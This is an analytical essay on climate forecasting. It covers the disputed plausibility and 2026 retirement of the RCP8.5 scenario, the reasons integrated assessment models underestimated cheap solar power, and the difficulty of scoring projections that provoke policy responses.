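The design of the RCP set made the mistake easy. The 2011 overview described RCP8.5 as a baseline, RCP2.6 as a scenario with emission cuts, and the other two as stabilisation scenarios. Climate scientists who wanted a no-policy scenario therefore had only one labelled as such, although many published baselines had forcing close to RCP6.0. Burgess and colleagues note that RCP8.5 was also the closest of the four RCPs to the median emissions of the energy modellers' baselines in the fifth assessment.

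Official reports avoided the phrase but still used RCP8.5 in the same way. The IPCC's 2019 report on the ocean and frozen regions concentrated on RCP2.6 and RCP8.5, and the 2018 US National Climate Assessment on RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. Readers could easily assume that the higher scenario was the future without climate policy, and that the difference between the two scenarios was the benefit of acting.

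### The critics and the defence

Jesse Ausubel had objected to the same kind of assumption before the RCPs existed. As a reviewer of the IPCC's first report, he called its 1990 "Business as Usual" scenario "Brezhnevite". In a 1995 paper he pointed out that the carbon intensity of the world's energy had been falling for more than a century without any climate policy, whereas the scenario assumed it would stop falling and then rise. Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, treats his objection as perhaps the first statement of the flaw that ended RCP8.5.

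The detailed critique concerned coal. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2016) traced the baselines' high coal use to reserve estimates from twenty years earlier, which suggested that coal would last 300 years or more at the current rate of mining. Modellers therefore treated it as an almost unlimited fallback for when oil and gas grew scarce after 2050. BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017) explains that the old estimates covered all the coal geologists had identified, not just the part that might be recoverable. Over those two decades, better surveys cut the estimated reserves by two-thirds. Baselines commonly assumed that the world would burn many times the remaining reserves, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that such scenarios should not be presented as business as usual. In a separate 2017 paper, they called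 the return to coal in RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely".

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and that RCP4.5 or RCP6.0 was a more realistic baseline.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year with a defence based on cumulative emissions. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so warming depends more on total emissions than on those of any one year. They projected that total emissions up to 2050 under existing policies would be closer to RCP8.5 than to any other RCP. Burgess and colleagues objected that this held only if future land-use emissions were far higher than in any SSP, to make up for burning less fossil fuel than in RCP8.5. Another weakness is that a running total changes slowly, so it can stay near a scenario's total for years after annual emissions have diverged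 from the scenario. Even a perfect match in 2050 would not support the scenario's projections for later decades, which assumed that coal would replace oil and gas.

Gavin Schmidt (2026) offers a stronger defence of RCP8.5 in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, arguing that climate modellers need a high case whatever story lies behind it. Slower uptake of carbon by land and sea, or a more sensitive climate, could produce the same warming from lower emissions. For its last assessment the IPCC averaged models at the point where each reached 3 or 4°C of warming, and enough models reached those levels only in the SSP5-8.5 runs. Schmidt also notes that models of the Greenland ice sheet melted more slowly than the real one even under RCP8.5, so too much forcing might give a more realistic answer. That argument depends on one error offsetting another, as in Mitchell's 1970 projection, and nobody can be sure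 the two are the same size. The other uses are sound, and Pielke, replying under Schmidt's post, agreed that extreme scenarios have plenty of legitimate scientific uses.

### The retirement of April 2026

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, the design paper for the next round of climate model runs, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cited the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions.

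A group under the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling centres, made the scenarios and retired them. In May President Trump announced that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong, but *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) pointed out that the IPCC had neither made nor retired the scenarios.

Schmidt called the controversy "bad faith", since every round of model runs gets new scenarios and this one had been planned for years. He is right about the schedule, but the content of the update was unusual. After barely moving in three rounds, the top of the range fell by more than a degree because the scenario developers no longer considered the old top scenario plausible. Pielke says that they also declared SSP3-7.0 implausible. The paper names only SSP5-8.5 as implausible, although its new High scenario, meant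 to be "as high as plausible", is below SSP3-7.0.

The final emissions data followed on 1 September. The table gives Hausfather's figures, with the highest and lowest of the main SSP scenarios for comparison.

| Scenario | Main assumption | CO2 emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | Fossil-fuelled growth, no climate policy | about 7,600 | 4.7 |
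| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 |
| Medium | Policies of 2025 stay in place | 2,814 | 2.9 |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 |
| Low-to-Negative | Late cuts, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7 |
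| Very Low | As little warming above 1.5°C as plausible | 310 | 1.6 |
| SSP1-1.9 (old) | Rapid cuts from 2020 | about 110 | 1.5 |

Emissions at the top of the range have halved, but warming has fallen by less than a third, partly because the world has already warmed by nearly 1.5°C. Further warming from today's level falls from about 3.2 to 1.8°C, or by a little over 40%. Because the climate's response is also uncertain, warming under High ranges from 2.6 to 4.4°C. It continues after 2100, with about a 60% chance of passing 4°C by 2150. In May Schmidt expected High to reach RCP8.5's level of forcing only about 20 years later than RCP8.5 does, but he was working from provisional figures. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) puts fossil fuel emissions in the final version at 3,438 billion tonnes, a fifth less than the 4,349 billion in the April placeholder.

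The low end of the range was also wrong. SSP1-1.9 had emissions falling steeply from 2020, which did not happen, and its replacement emits nearly three times as much. Every scenario that now returns warming to about 1.5°C first exceeds it and then relies on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Even the Very Low scenario requires removing 655 billion tonnes by 2150.

The economic inputs also changed, in a direction that supports Burgess and colleagues' findings. In 2024 modellers raised the SSPs' population projections, from 8.9 billion to about 9.9 billion people in 2100 in the middle storyline, and lowered income per person by 10 to 25% in most storylines. These changes partly offset each other in the Kaya identity. In the highest-emissions scenario, the fuel mix changed more. Coal use in High reaches 1.5 times the 2025 level by 2100, compared with roughly a fivefold rise in RCP8.5.

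Pielke accepts that level of coal as extreme but plausible, but he objects to High's carbon intensity, which falls at its historical rate until 2050 and then stops falling. By his figures, the world emitted 0.554 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year of energy in 1990 and 0.516 in 2024. Extending the trend since 1900 gives him 0.370 in 2100, compared with 0.471 in High. But carbon intensity has fallen only about half as fast since 1990 as in the trend he uses. Extending the slower rate gives about 0.44, which is much closer to High, so his objection depends a good deal on whether cheap renewables return the decline to its earlier pace.

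### Whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible

Pielke argues that RCP8.5 is implausible. In a passage that a reader quoted under Schmidt's post, he writes that the return to coal "alone settles the question of plausibility", because the scenario needs five times the proven reserves. The size of that excess counts against RCP8.5, but exceeding reserves does not by itself make a scenario implausible. Reserves are only what companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology, and Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that the High scenario also burns considerably more fossil fuel than the world's reserves, though less than the total resources thought to exist.

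Hausfather, Peters and Forster accept that RCP8.5 was never likely, and that a tripling of emissions may not have been particularly plausible even in 2011. But they maintain that the world has also changed. When the scenario appeared, global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly half, and solar power was expensive. In their view, a doubling of emissions by 2100 was possible then, but the world is no longer heading for one. They attribute about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference between RCP8.5 and the new Medium scenario to progress in policy and technology. This estimate assumes that the world was on the path given by the average of the modellers' baselines. Chris Smith, a co-author of the CMIP7 paper, goes further. He told Carbon Brief that in 2010 RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future".

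The record supports Pielke on coal. Ausubel published his objection sixteen years before RCP8.5 appeared, and estimates of reserves had been falling for much of that time. Hausfather and his co-authors have the stronger argument about the wider range. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, and critics at the time worried more that scenarios were too low. A modeller in 2011 had good reason to include a scenario with far more fossil fuel use, but not to assume that much coal, and nobody had good reason to call the result business as usual.

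The label affected research. Suppose a study uses SSP5-8.5 as the no-policy future and the new Low scenario as the result of strong policy. It will then credit policy with avoiding 2.9°C of warming. If warming without policy would actually have been 3.5°C, the average of the baselines, the benefit is 1.7°C and the study overstates it by about 70%. Pielke says that tens of thousands of studies using the retired scenarios need careful reconsideration. That is reasonable for studies that treated those scenarios as the expected future or used them to estimate when some harm would occur. A study of what happens to crops at 3°C of warming is much less affected, because the answer depends little on which emissions path led there.

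Slow updating made the problem worse. IAM teams completed the SSP scenarios in 2015–17 using data up to 2015, and the IPCC still relied on them in 2021. Schmidt, who disagrees with Pielke about nearly everything else here, thinks a decade between updates is far too long and yearly updates are feasible. He also reports that banks and consultants have used the scenarios as if they were predictions.

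Van Vuuren and colleagues have tried to prevent a repeat by stating that High is not business as usual and that Medium is not the "most likely" outcome. They give no probabilities because, they say, the methods for producing them involve judgements that many researchers do not share. Pielke suggests treating the range between Medium-to-Low and Medium as the reference case, but expects some researchers to use High instead, despite the warning.

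## Technology costs: why the models missed cheap solar power

The baselines that relied on coal also greatly overestimated the cost of solar power. In the Kaya identity, technology costs act mainly through carbon intensity, because power companies burn less coal when another source of electricity is cheaper. These costs also determine an IAM's estimate of how expensive climate policy will be, and whether its results support cutting emissions now or later.

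### Three ways to represent technical change

The simplest method is to assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, which makes them exogenous, as in DICE. Grubb, Wieners and Yang report in *Modeling myths* (2021) that the technology component of DICE's cost of cutting emissions falls by 0.5% a year, so it takes 80 years to fall by a third. Forecasters often call a steady percentage decline Moore's law, after the trend in computer chips.

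Learning by doing makes cost depend on how much of a technology people have already produced. As output grows, manufacturers find cheaper methods and build bigger factories, supply chains develop, and lenders charge less because they see less risk. Wright's law describes the pattern:

C = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

C is the cost of one unit and x is cumulative production, meaning everything made so far. C₀ and x₀ are their starting values, and b sets how strongly cost responds to production. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by the same percentage each time. That percentage is the learning rate:

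learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

When b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, meaning that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024 and reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its original level. Doublings come more slowly as a technology becomes common, because each one requires as much new production as all earlier production combined.

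In other models, research spending builds up a stock of knowledge, and clean energy gets cheaper as the stock grows. Grubb and colleagues describe two variants of DICE, called R&DICE and ENTICE, in which the planner funds this research partly by giving up more productive research elsewhere. Using more clean energy does not directly make it cheaper in either variant.

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same cost curve while production grows at a steady percentage rate. Solar output grew by an average of 44% a year over thirty years, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). At that pace cumulative production doubles about every 1.9 years, so a 20% learning rate lowers costs by 11% a year. If growth slowed to 2% a year, Wright's law would eventually give a decline of only 0.6% a year, while Moore's law would still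 give 11%. Data from the years of fast growth therefore can't easily show which law is right.

### What the models projected for solar power

In a comparison project called AMPERE, nine IAM teams projected how fast the cost of installing a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020. Way and colleagues compared all 2,905 of the teams' projections with the outcome.

| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) |
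|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Fastest projections | Under 6% | Over 54 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

In the average projection, the 2020 cost of solar power was nearly four times the actual cost, and even in the projection with the fastest decline, it was more than two and a half times the actual cost.

The 2,905 projections covered many different assumptions and none came close, so the modellers' usual defence, that a projection holds only under its assumptions, is weak here. Way and colleagues also looked separately at scenarios with the strictest climate policy and the fastest technical progress, and even these scenarios put the cost of solar electricity far above its real level.

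Projections of how much solar power people would build were also much too low. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA expected solar capacity to grow by 16 to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but it grew by an average of 38%. Ten years of growth at 38% multiplies capacity by 25, compared with 5.7 at half that rate. Modellers often used the IEA's figures to calibrate IPCC scenarios, so the figures affected the IAMs too. The campaign group Greenpeace favours solar power but also projected too little growth, so hostility to the technology can't fully explain the low projections.

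Creutzig was summarising *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (2017), which he and his colleagues had just published. They noted that the IPCC's fifth assessment had emphasised bioenergy and carbon capture but had not treated solar power as strategically important. In a set of scenarios that fed into that assessment and kept warming below 2°C, solar power supplied about 5 to 17% of the world's electricity in 2050. Creutzig's team put the observed growth and costs into REMIND, one of the process-based IAMs, and revised its learning rates. Solar power then supplied 30 to 50% of electricity in 2050, without subsidies. This suggests that much of the shortfall came from the numbers modellers had put into the models, and that an IAM can represent cheap solar power if those numbers are changed.

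Projections of solar capacity in 2050 also varied by a factor of about a hundred across the 1,550 scenarios that Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021) collected in *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*. The scenarios in IPCC reports had less solar power and higher capital costs than the rest. General features of a scenario, such as the kind of organisation that made it, the type of model and the policies it assumed, accounted for much of the spread.

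In *Drivers of photovoltaic uncertainty*, a commentary on this research, Eker concludes that who made a scenario, and when and how, mattered more than the science in it. The evidence isn't quite strong enough to support that conclusion because, as Eker acknowledges, only 116 of the 1,550 scenarios came with explicit cost data, so the main analysis left cost assumptions out. The type of organisation may have mattered partly because different organisations assumed different costs. Jaxa-Rozen gave another explanation in pv magazine's *Guessing game with 1550 PV outcome scenarios* (2021), which is that IPCC scenarios concentrate on the type and ambition of climate policy and only recently began to model solar technology in detail.

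In *Solar photovoltaics is ready to power a sustainable future*, also from 2021, Marta Victoria and colleagues similarly found that many scenarios had far less solar capacity than solar specialists expected. Schoechle's review of the paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, lists the faults it identified, including outdated manufacturing costs, restrictive assumptions about power grids and a very long cycle for revising the models. The paper grew out of a conference session on fully renewable energy, so Victoria and colleagues might be expected to be optimistic about solar power, but the optimists had the better record on past costs.

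### Where the error came from

Several common assumptions can each make projected costs fall more slowly. The table applies Wright's law to an imaginary technology that starts at a cost of 100. Its first row roughly matches the growth of solar production. Grubb and colleagues report that world capacity grew from 15 to 500 gigawatts within a decade, about five doublings.

| Assumptions | Cost after ten years |
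|---|---|
| 20% learning rate, five doublings | 33 |
| 10% learning rate, five doublings | 59 |
| 20% learning rate, five doublings, cost floor of 40 | 60 |
| 20% learning rate, growth limited to two doublings | 64 |
| 10% learning rate, two doublings, cost floor of 40 | 89 |

**Cost floors.** A floor is a level below which the modeller assumes the cost will never fall. Many models apply learning only to the part of the cost above the floor F:

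C = F + (C₀ − F) × (x / x₀)^(−b)

The floor therefore affects costs long before they reach it. In the example, the first doubling cuts the cost by 12% instead of 20%. Way and colleagues found floors in at least nine IAMs, including MESSAGE, REMIND and GCAM, but no hard evidence for their values. Real solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors, and modellers then set lower ones. Some modellers justify floors by arguing that learning slows as a technology matures, but Way and colleagues saw no obvious sign of this in a database of more than 100 technologies. They accept that a floor may make sense for bioenergy, because farmers will grow food instead if energy crops pay too little.

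**Limits on growth.** Learning by doing creates a feedback loop in which lower costs lead to more construction, which lowers costs again. Many IAMs also assume that investors foresee future costs perfectly. Without a limit on growth, such a model may put nearly all its investment into one technology as soon as that technology becomes slightly cheaper than its rivals. Modellers have good reason to set a limit, since real industries need time to train workers and build factories. But there is little evidence on where the limit should be, and the limits modellers chose for solar power were too tight. The feedback loop also amplifies small errors, a problem that also affects models of AI research that speeds itself up.

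The same feedback makes the calculations difficult. Grubb and colleagues report that most teams contributing to IPCC assessments ran their models without induced innovation, meaning technical progress that responds to prices, policy or use. Grubb's institute built a version of the TIAM model with learning by doing, but stopped using it because it was slow, unstable and hard to supply with reliable numbers. Way and colleagues, however, describe Wright's law as widely used in IAMs. Both accounts can be true, because a team can use Wright's law to prepare a cost schedule and then keep that schedule fixed during the run.

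The solar cost projections that Way and colleagues examined started from 2010 even when modellers produced them years later. When costs fall by 15% a year, a five-year-old starting figure is 2.3 times the current cost. In *Are we too pessimistic?* (2025), Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues traced the costs in one scenario for Europe to a second study, which had taken them from a third. They suspect that the original figures dated from 2015.

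Some studies used learning rates well below the historical rate for solar panels, which Creutzig puts at about 23%. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues found a global study that used about 9% for rooftop systems, and others that used about 10% for panels in the short term. A lower rate can be reasonable for a complete system, because wiring, labour and permits may get cheaper more slowly than the panels. The chosen rate still makes a large difference, as the first two rows of the table show.

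Many models represented climate policy as a single carbon price across the whole economy, but governments instead supported solar power specifically, for example through Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity. A carbon price favours the options that are already cheapest, and solar power was not one of them in the 2000s. Models without targeted subsidies therefore left out the early construction that brought solar costs down.

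None of these studies divides the solar error among its causes, which would be hard because their effects multiply. Wright's law gives a rough idea of the proportions. At a 20% learning rate, the average AMPERE projection corresponds to cumulative production growing only 2.3-fold in a decade, compared with about thirtyfold in reality. So underestimating construction could explain most of the error even if the learning rate was right, although cost floors and high starting costs were among the reasons the models projected so little of it.

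### How a fixed cost path favours waiting

In DICE and similar models, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year takes the form

cost = c(t) × μ^θ

where μ is the share of emissions that policy removes, θ makes deep cuts disproportionately expensive, and c(t) falls on a fixed schedule. Nothing in the formula refers to earlier years. Removing half of emissions in 2050 costs the same whether the world removed 45% the year before or nothing at all. Early action doesn't lower later costs, while waiting does, so the planner has a reason to delay.

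Suppose a government spends $100 billion more on solar power than the same electricity from coal would have cost, and that this doubles cumulative production. DICE counts only the avoided emissions as a benefit. But with a 20% learning rate, the doubling also makes later panels 20% cheaper, which saves $200 billion if the world would otherwise have spent $1 trillion on them. The programme's benefit excludes any savings that other buyers would have brought about anyway. If they would have caused the same doubling five years later, only the savings in those five years count.

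Grubb and colleagues changed DICE to see how much this matters. They split the cost into a lasting part, which the world pays for as long as it keeps emissions down, and a transitional part, which it pays only while making the change:

cost = c(t) × [(1 − p) × μ^θ + p × k × (rate of change of μ)^θ]

The share p, which they call pliability, is the transitional part, and k depends on how long an energy transition takes, which they set at 30 years. When p is 0, the model is ordinary DICE, which begins by spending 0.055% of world output on cutting emissions, and warming reaches 3°C in 2100. When p is 1, the model begins by spending about 0.3%, more than five times as much, and warming stays below 2.3°C.

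The fivefold increase is a high-end case. Grubb and colleagues think the real value of p lies between 0.5 and 1, but they offer this as a proposition for further research. Part of the increase also comes from inertia. In the modified model, rapid change costs more than gradual change, so the planner would start early even if clean energy never became cheaper with use. The experiment shows convincingly that DICE's results depend on an assumption its users seldom examine, but its estimate of how much to spend is much less certain.

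Models in which research spending lowers costs can also support waiting. In a 2000 analysis cited by Grubb and colleagues, Goulder and Mathai found that the best policy in this case is to cut emissions less at first and wait for the results. If costs fall through learning by doing instead, the best early cuts could in theory be larger or smaller, because future cuts become cheaper but present ones bring experience. In their numerical example, learning by doing favoured earlier cuts. Two modellers who agree on how fast clean energy will get cheaper could therefore give governments opposite advice if they disagree about the cause.

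### Technologies that did worse than expected

By contrast, Creutzig found that the models' cost projections for solar power's rivals were too low, and in some cases missed cost increases altogether. The scenarios he reviewed gave a large role to nuclear power, biomass and coal with carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide from power stations or factories and stores it underground.

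Companies have used carbon capture and storage (CCS) commercially for about fifty years, mostly to push more oil out of old fields. Way and colleagues report that its costs have not declined in that time. A coal plant with CCS also needs coal, which costs about the same after inflation as it did 140 years ago. In a 2021 working-paper version of their study, they argued that within a few decades such plants would probably be unable to compete with renewables even if the capture equipment were free.

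Fast growth does not always bring costs down. In the 1970s nuclear power grew about as fast as solar and wind power have grown recently, yet its costs rose. Way and colleagues estimate that replacing fossil fuels mainly with nuclear power would cost about $25 trillion more by 2070 than keeping the present energy system. Their earlier working paper put the difference at about $15 trillion, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

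The models overestimated the cost of solar power and underestimated the cost of other options, such as CCS. These errors partly offset each other in estimates of the total cost of climate policy, but they compounded each other in the choice of what to build. A government that followed the scenarios would have put too little money into solar power and too much into CCS.

Renewable energy has also sometimes done worse than projected. Non-fossil energy fell short of the IPCC's 1992 scenarios. More recently, Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues found that electricity from rooftop solar panels cost more on average than even the highest projections, perhaps because the global average mixes very different regions. Projections for offshore wind were close to the real costs. The large, consistent errors were in the projections for big solar plants and batteries.

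### Objections to Wright's law

#### Cause or correlation

Wright's law describes a correlation between cost and cumulative production, but doesn't establish which causes the other. Nordhaus argued in 2014 that the usual way of measuring learning rates can attribute cost declines to learning when they have another cause. Suppose solar costs fall by 5% a year because of progress in other industries, and learning by doing has no effect. Demand grows by 20% a year regardless of price, and by a further 1% for every 1% fall in price. Production then grows by about 25% a year while the cost falls by 5%. Plotting cost against production would give a learning rate of 13%, although the true rate is zero.

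Way and colleagues respond with a study of American military production in the Second World War. The government ordered tanks because it needed them, not because they had become cheaper, so falling costs could not have caused the rise in production. Production also rose and then dropped sharply, which makes its effect easier to separate from a steady trend. The study attributed about half of the fall in costs to production and half to general progress. If the same split applied to solar power, a measured learning rate of 20% would mean that each doubling of cumulative production itself reduced costs by about 11%.

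Research on energy supports the same conclusion. Carbon Brief's *Why the low carbon transition may be much cheaper than models predict* (2021) summarises a review of 228 articles. The review put the average learning rate for solar power at around 20% over much of the past forty years. Studies that removed the effects of research funding and material prices generally found lower but still clearly positive rates. Few studies tested whether deployment lowers costs or lower costs increase deployment, but those that did found that deployment had a strong effect on costs. Michael Grubb led both this review and *Modeling myths*, so the two are not independent.

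The objection only slightly weakens Wright's law as a forecasting tool, because the forecast is the same whatever the cause, as long as production keeps growing at its usual rate. It matters much more to the case for subsidies, which depends on how much of the cost decline production causes. If it causes half, the $200 billion saving in the earlier example shrinks to about $110 billion, which would still just cover the cost of the programme.

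#### Choosing winners afterwards

Learning curves look more reliable than they are when people illustrate them with famous successes such as solar power. Way and colleagues themselves say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. A modeller who assumed in 1975 that nuclear power would have a 20% learning rate would have been badly wrong.

One alternative is to estimate each technology's rate of improvement from its own past, because technologies that have improved steadily tend to keep doing so. Researchers tested this method on 50 technologies, making about 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years with only the data available at each starting date. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. A forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law, and so made without hindsight, also came much closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than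 any IAM or IEA projection of the time.

The 50 technologies in these tests probably include too many survivors, because technologies that companies abandon early seldom leave long records. Way and colleagues' own hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries used the real production figures for later years and projected only the cost, whereas the IAMs had to project both. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence for the mechanism, but they don't show that anyone could have foreseen how much solar power the world would build. The method also did worse for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, because their cost record was short and erratic.

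More detailed formulas have not solved the problem. One that combined Wright's law with Moore's law made far worse forecasts than either law alone, because the data were too limited to estimate the extra parameter it needed.

#### Integration costs

Analysts usually compare power sources by levelised cost, which is the lifetime cost of a plant divided by the electricity it produces. By this measure, electricity counts the same at noon as at midnight. A grid that relies on solar power also needs storage, longer power lines or backup plants, and Creutzig expected the amount of solar power people build to depend on the cost of storage rather than the cost of panels.

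This is a good reason not to judge solar power by the price of panels alone, but it doesn't explain the errors in the 2,905 projections, which covered only the cost of installing solar systems. Models can also overstate integration costs. Victoria and colleagues attribute the low solar shares in IAMs partly to limiting assumptions about the grid, and Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues note that models with coarse resolution in time and space tend to overstate these costs.

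Way and colleagues added storage and a larger grid to their estimate. Their working paper allowed for enough storage to run the world for a month without sun or wind. In the final version, replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 had roughly an 80% chance of costing less than keeping the present energy system, even ignoring climate damage. That probability accounts for uncertainty about technology costs, but not for the chance that planning disputes, politics or slow grid construction delay the transition. Way and colleagues acknowledge such delays but did not set out to model them.

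### What changed by 2025 and 2026

Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues compared 40 studies published since 2020, containing more than 150 scenarios, with market costs. Most of the studies match present costs, which earlier ones often did not. They also project lower future costs than earlier studies did. For example, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory projected in 2015 that a large solar plant would cost $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050, while the 2024 edition of its projections gave $700. According to pv magazine, the projected cost of electricity from such a plant fell from $91 to $21 per megawatt-hour.

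The newer projections still tend to flatten after 2030. The average cost of large solar plants worldwide had fallen to about $500 per kilowatt by the end of 2023, and about half of the projections for 2050 were higher than that. This comparison slightly exaggerates the error, because prices were unusually low in 2023. They had risen during the supply shortages of 2021 and 2022, then plunged when polysilicon, the main raw material of most panels, became cheap again. A projection for 2050 doesn't have to match that low, but it would need an explanation for why 27 more years of construction should bring no further savings. Only a handful of the 40 studies described how they had forecast costs at all.

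Other researchers study how technologies grow rather than what they cost. New technologies tend to follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves and develops a method based on how earlier technologies spread. Better growth forecasts would also help predict costs, because Wright's law gives a cost only for a given amount of production.

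In the CMIP7 High scenario, carbon intensity stays flat after 2050. This would be surprising if learning by doing kept making solar power and batteries cheaper, but it is easier to defend as a result of the policy rollback that the scenario assumes.

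## Policy response: scoring a forecast that people act on

Publishing a projection of harm can lead people to prevent the harm. If governments read that emissions will triple and close their coal plants in response, emissions won't triple, and the projection will look wrong when compared with the outcome. But a projection that was far too high from the start will look wrong in the same way. In 2026 climate researchers and their critics argued over which explanation applied to the highest emissions scenarios. Probably both did, but nobody can directly measure how much each contributed.

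### How a warning changes the outcome

Suppose air pollution would kill 100 people a year in a city if nobody acted, and the council cuts pollution by half a per cent for every death in the published projection. If scientists publish 100, the council halves pollution and 50 people die. If they try to be more realistic and publish 50, the council cuts pollution by only a quarter and 75 people die. Only a projection of about 67 comes true, because it leads the council to cut pollution by a third.

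The projection of 100 correctly described what would happen if the city did nothing. It was the least accurate of the three as a forecast but saved the most lives, so accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a warning was. Real governments don't respond to projections by a known rule, so climate modellers can't solve for the figure that will come true. They usually publish what would happen under stated policies and let readers decide how to respond.

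This reasoning can also excuse almost any exaggeration, since the author can always say that the warning worked. We would need evidence to accept that excuse, showing that people acted because of the hazard or the warning, and that their actions reduced the harm by about as much as the projection overstated it. The same standard applies to AI forecasts that assume no slowdown.

Publishing several conditional projections makes scoring easier. Suppose a modeller projects that a country's emissions will reach 60 million tonnes without a carbon tax and 50 million with one. The government introduces the tax, and emissions reach 54 million. Nobody can score the 60 million figure, because its condition was not met. The 50 million figure did apply, and it was 4 million too low. If the modeller had published only the no-tax figure, the outcome alone would not have shown whether the tax had prevented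 6 million tonnes of emissions or her projection had been 6 million too high.

### What a no-policy baseline can measure

A no-policy baseline describes a world without climate policy, which nobody will observe. The climate scientist Chris Smith told McSweeney and colleagues that modellers use such scenarios "to benchmark the actions of climate policy". The modeller runs an IAM once without the policy and once with it, keeping population, income growth and resources the same. The difference between the runs is the model's estimate of the policy's effect. If the modeller has overestimated population, emissions will be too high in both runs and part of the error will cancel, so the difference can be more accurate than the emissions level in either run. This method requires the two runs to differ only in policy, but RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 also differed in other ways.

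All of this holds even if the baseline is unlikely. Detlef van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" and had "never been a likely outcome". But a reader who mistakes a baseline for a forecast, as many did with RCP8.5, will expect too much harm. When that harm doesn't occur, they will either accuse the modellers of error or credit governments with preventing all of it.

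Politicians have made both mistakes. President Trump judged a no-policy scenario as if it had been a prediction when he announced that the RCP8.5 projections were "wrong". He had been more careful in his executive order of May 2025, where he objected only to federal agencies' misleading use of the scenario. In the other direction, governments at the COP30 climate conference in Brazil in November 2025 acknowledged "significant collective progress" towards the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. Pielke (2025), in *The Battle for Climate Science and Policy Past*, objected that their text presented flawed scenarios as a policy success. The scenario developers may have expected too much of their readers. Elsewhere Pielke quotes a participant in the process who warned that the RCPs "can start a life of their own".

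### How much of the gap is real progress

When Hausfather and colleagues credited real progress with about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and Medium in May 2026, they replaced RCP8.5 with the average of the baselines in the database for the IPCC's sixth assessment, which leads to about 3.5°C. Medium led to 2.8°C in their calculation, so they credited policy and technology with the difference:

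3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C

The other 1.0°C is the difference between an average baseline and one near the top of the range. The world was probably never heading for RCP8.5, so nobody can claim credit for avoiding that part. Hausfather applied the same split to SSP5-8.5 in September. His final figures are 4.7°C for that scenario and 2.9°C for Medium, which makes the gap 1.8°C. If the baseline average stays at 3.5°C, the credit is 0.6°C, so differences of a tenth of a degree deserve little weight.

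The estimate depends far more on the choice of counterfactual, the path the world would have taken without the progress. Some published baselines had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, roughly where Medium is now. The table shows the credit under three counterfactuals, using the May figures.

| Assumed path without progress | Warming in 2100 (°C) | Credit to progress (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest baselines | About 2.8 | About 0 |
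| Average baseline | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| RCP8.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

Hausfather and colleagues call the counterfactual "inherently unknowable" and say the true path may even lie outside the range of baselines. Nobody can observe how a world with the same wars, recessions and inventions would have developed without climate policy. Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of a single policy, such as a carbon tax in one country, by comparing that country with others. This doesn't work for the world as a whole, because there is no unaffected group of countries. For example, German subsidies made solar panels cheaper even in countries that had no climate policy.

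Waiting will not settle the question either. Even if the world follows Medium exactly until 2100, that would confirm only one of the two numbers in the subtraction.

The 0.7°C figure may be too low or too high. Hausfather and colleagues note that the IPCC database dates from 2022, so its baselines already include some of the fall in clean energy costs since 2011. Older baselines would probably have been higher and the credit larger. But Burgess and colleagues found that the baselines assumed too much income growth and too much coal. If the average baseline was too high for those reasons, part of the 0.7°C corrects a modelling error. Modellers who had correctly foreseen the cost of solar power under the subsidies already in place would also have drawn lower baselines, and the later fall in projected warming would have been smaller.

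Hausfather and colleagues support their starting point with two estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement: 3.5°C from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and 3.6°C from Climate Action Tracker, a project that assesses governments' climate policies. These show that 3.5°C was a common expectation at the time. They are weaker evidence about a world without climate policy, because Climate Action Tracker's figure included the effects of policies that governments had adopted by 2015.

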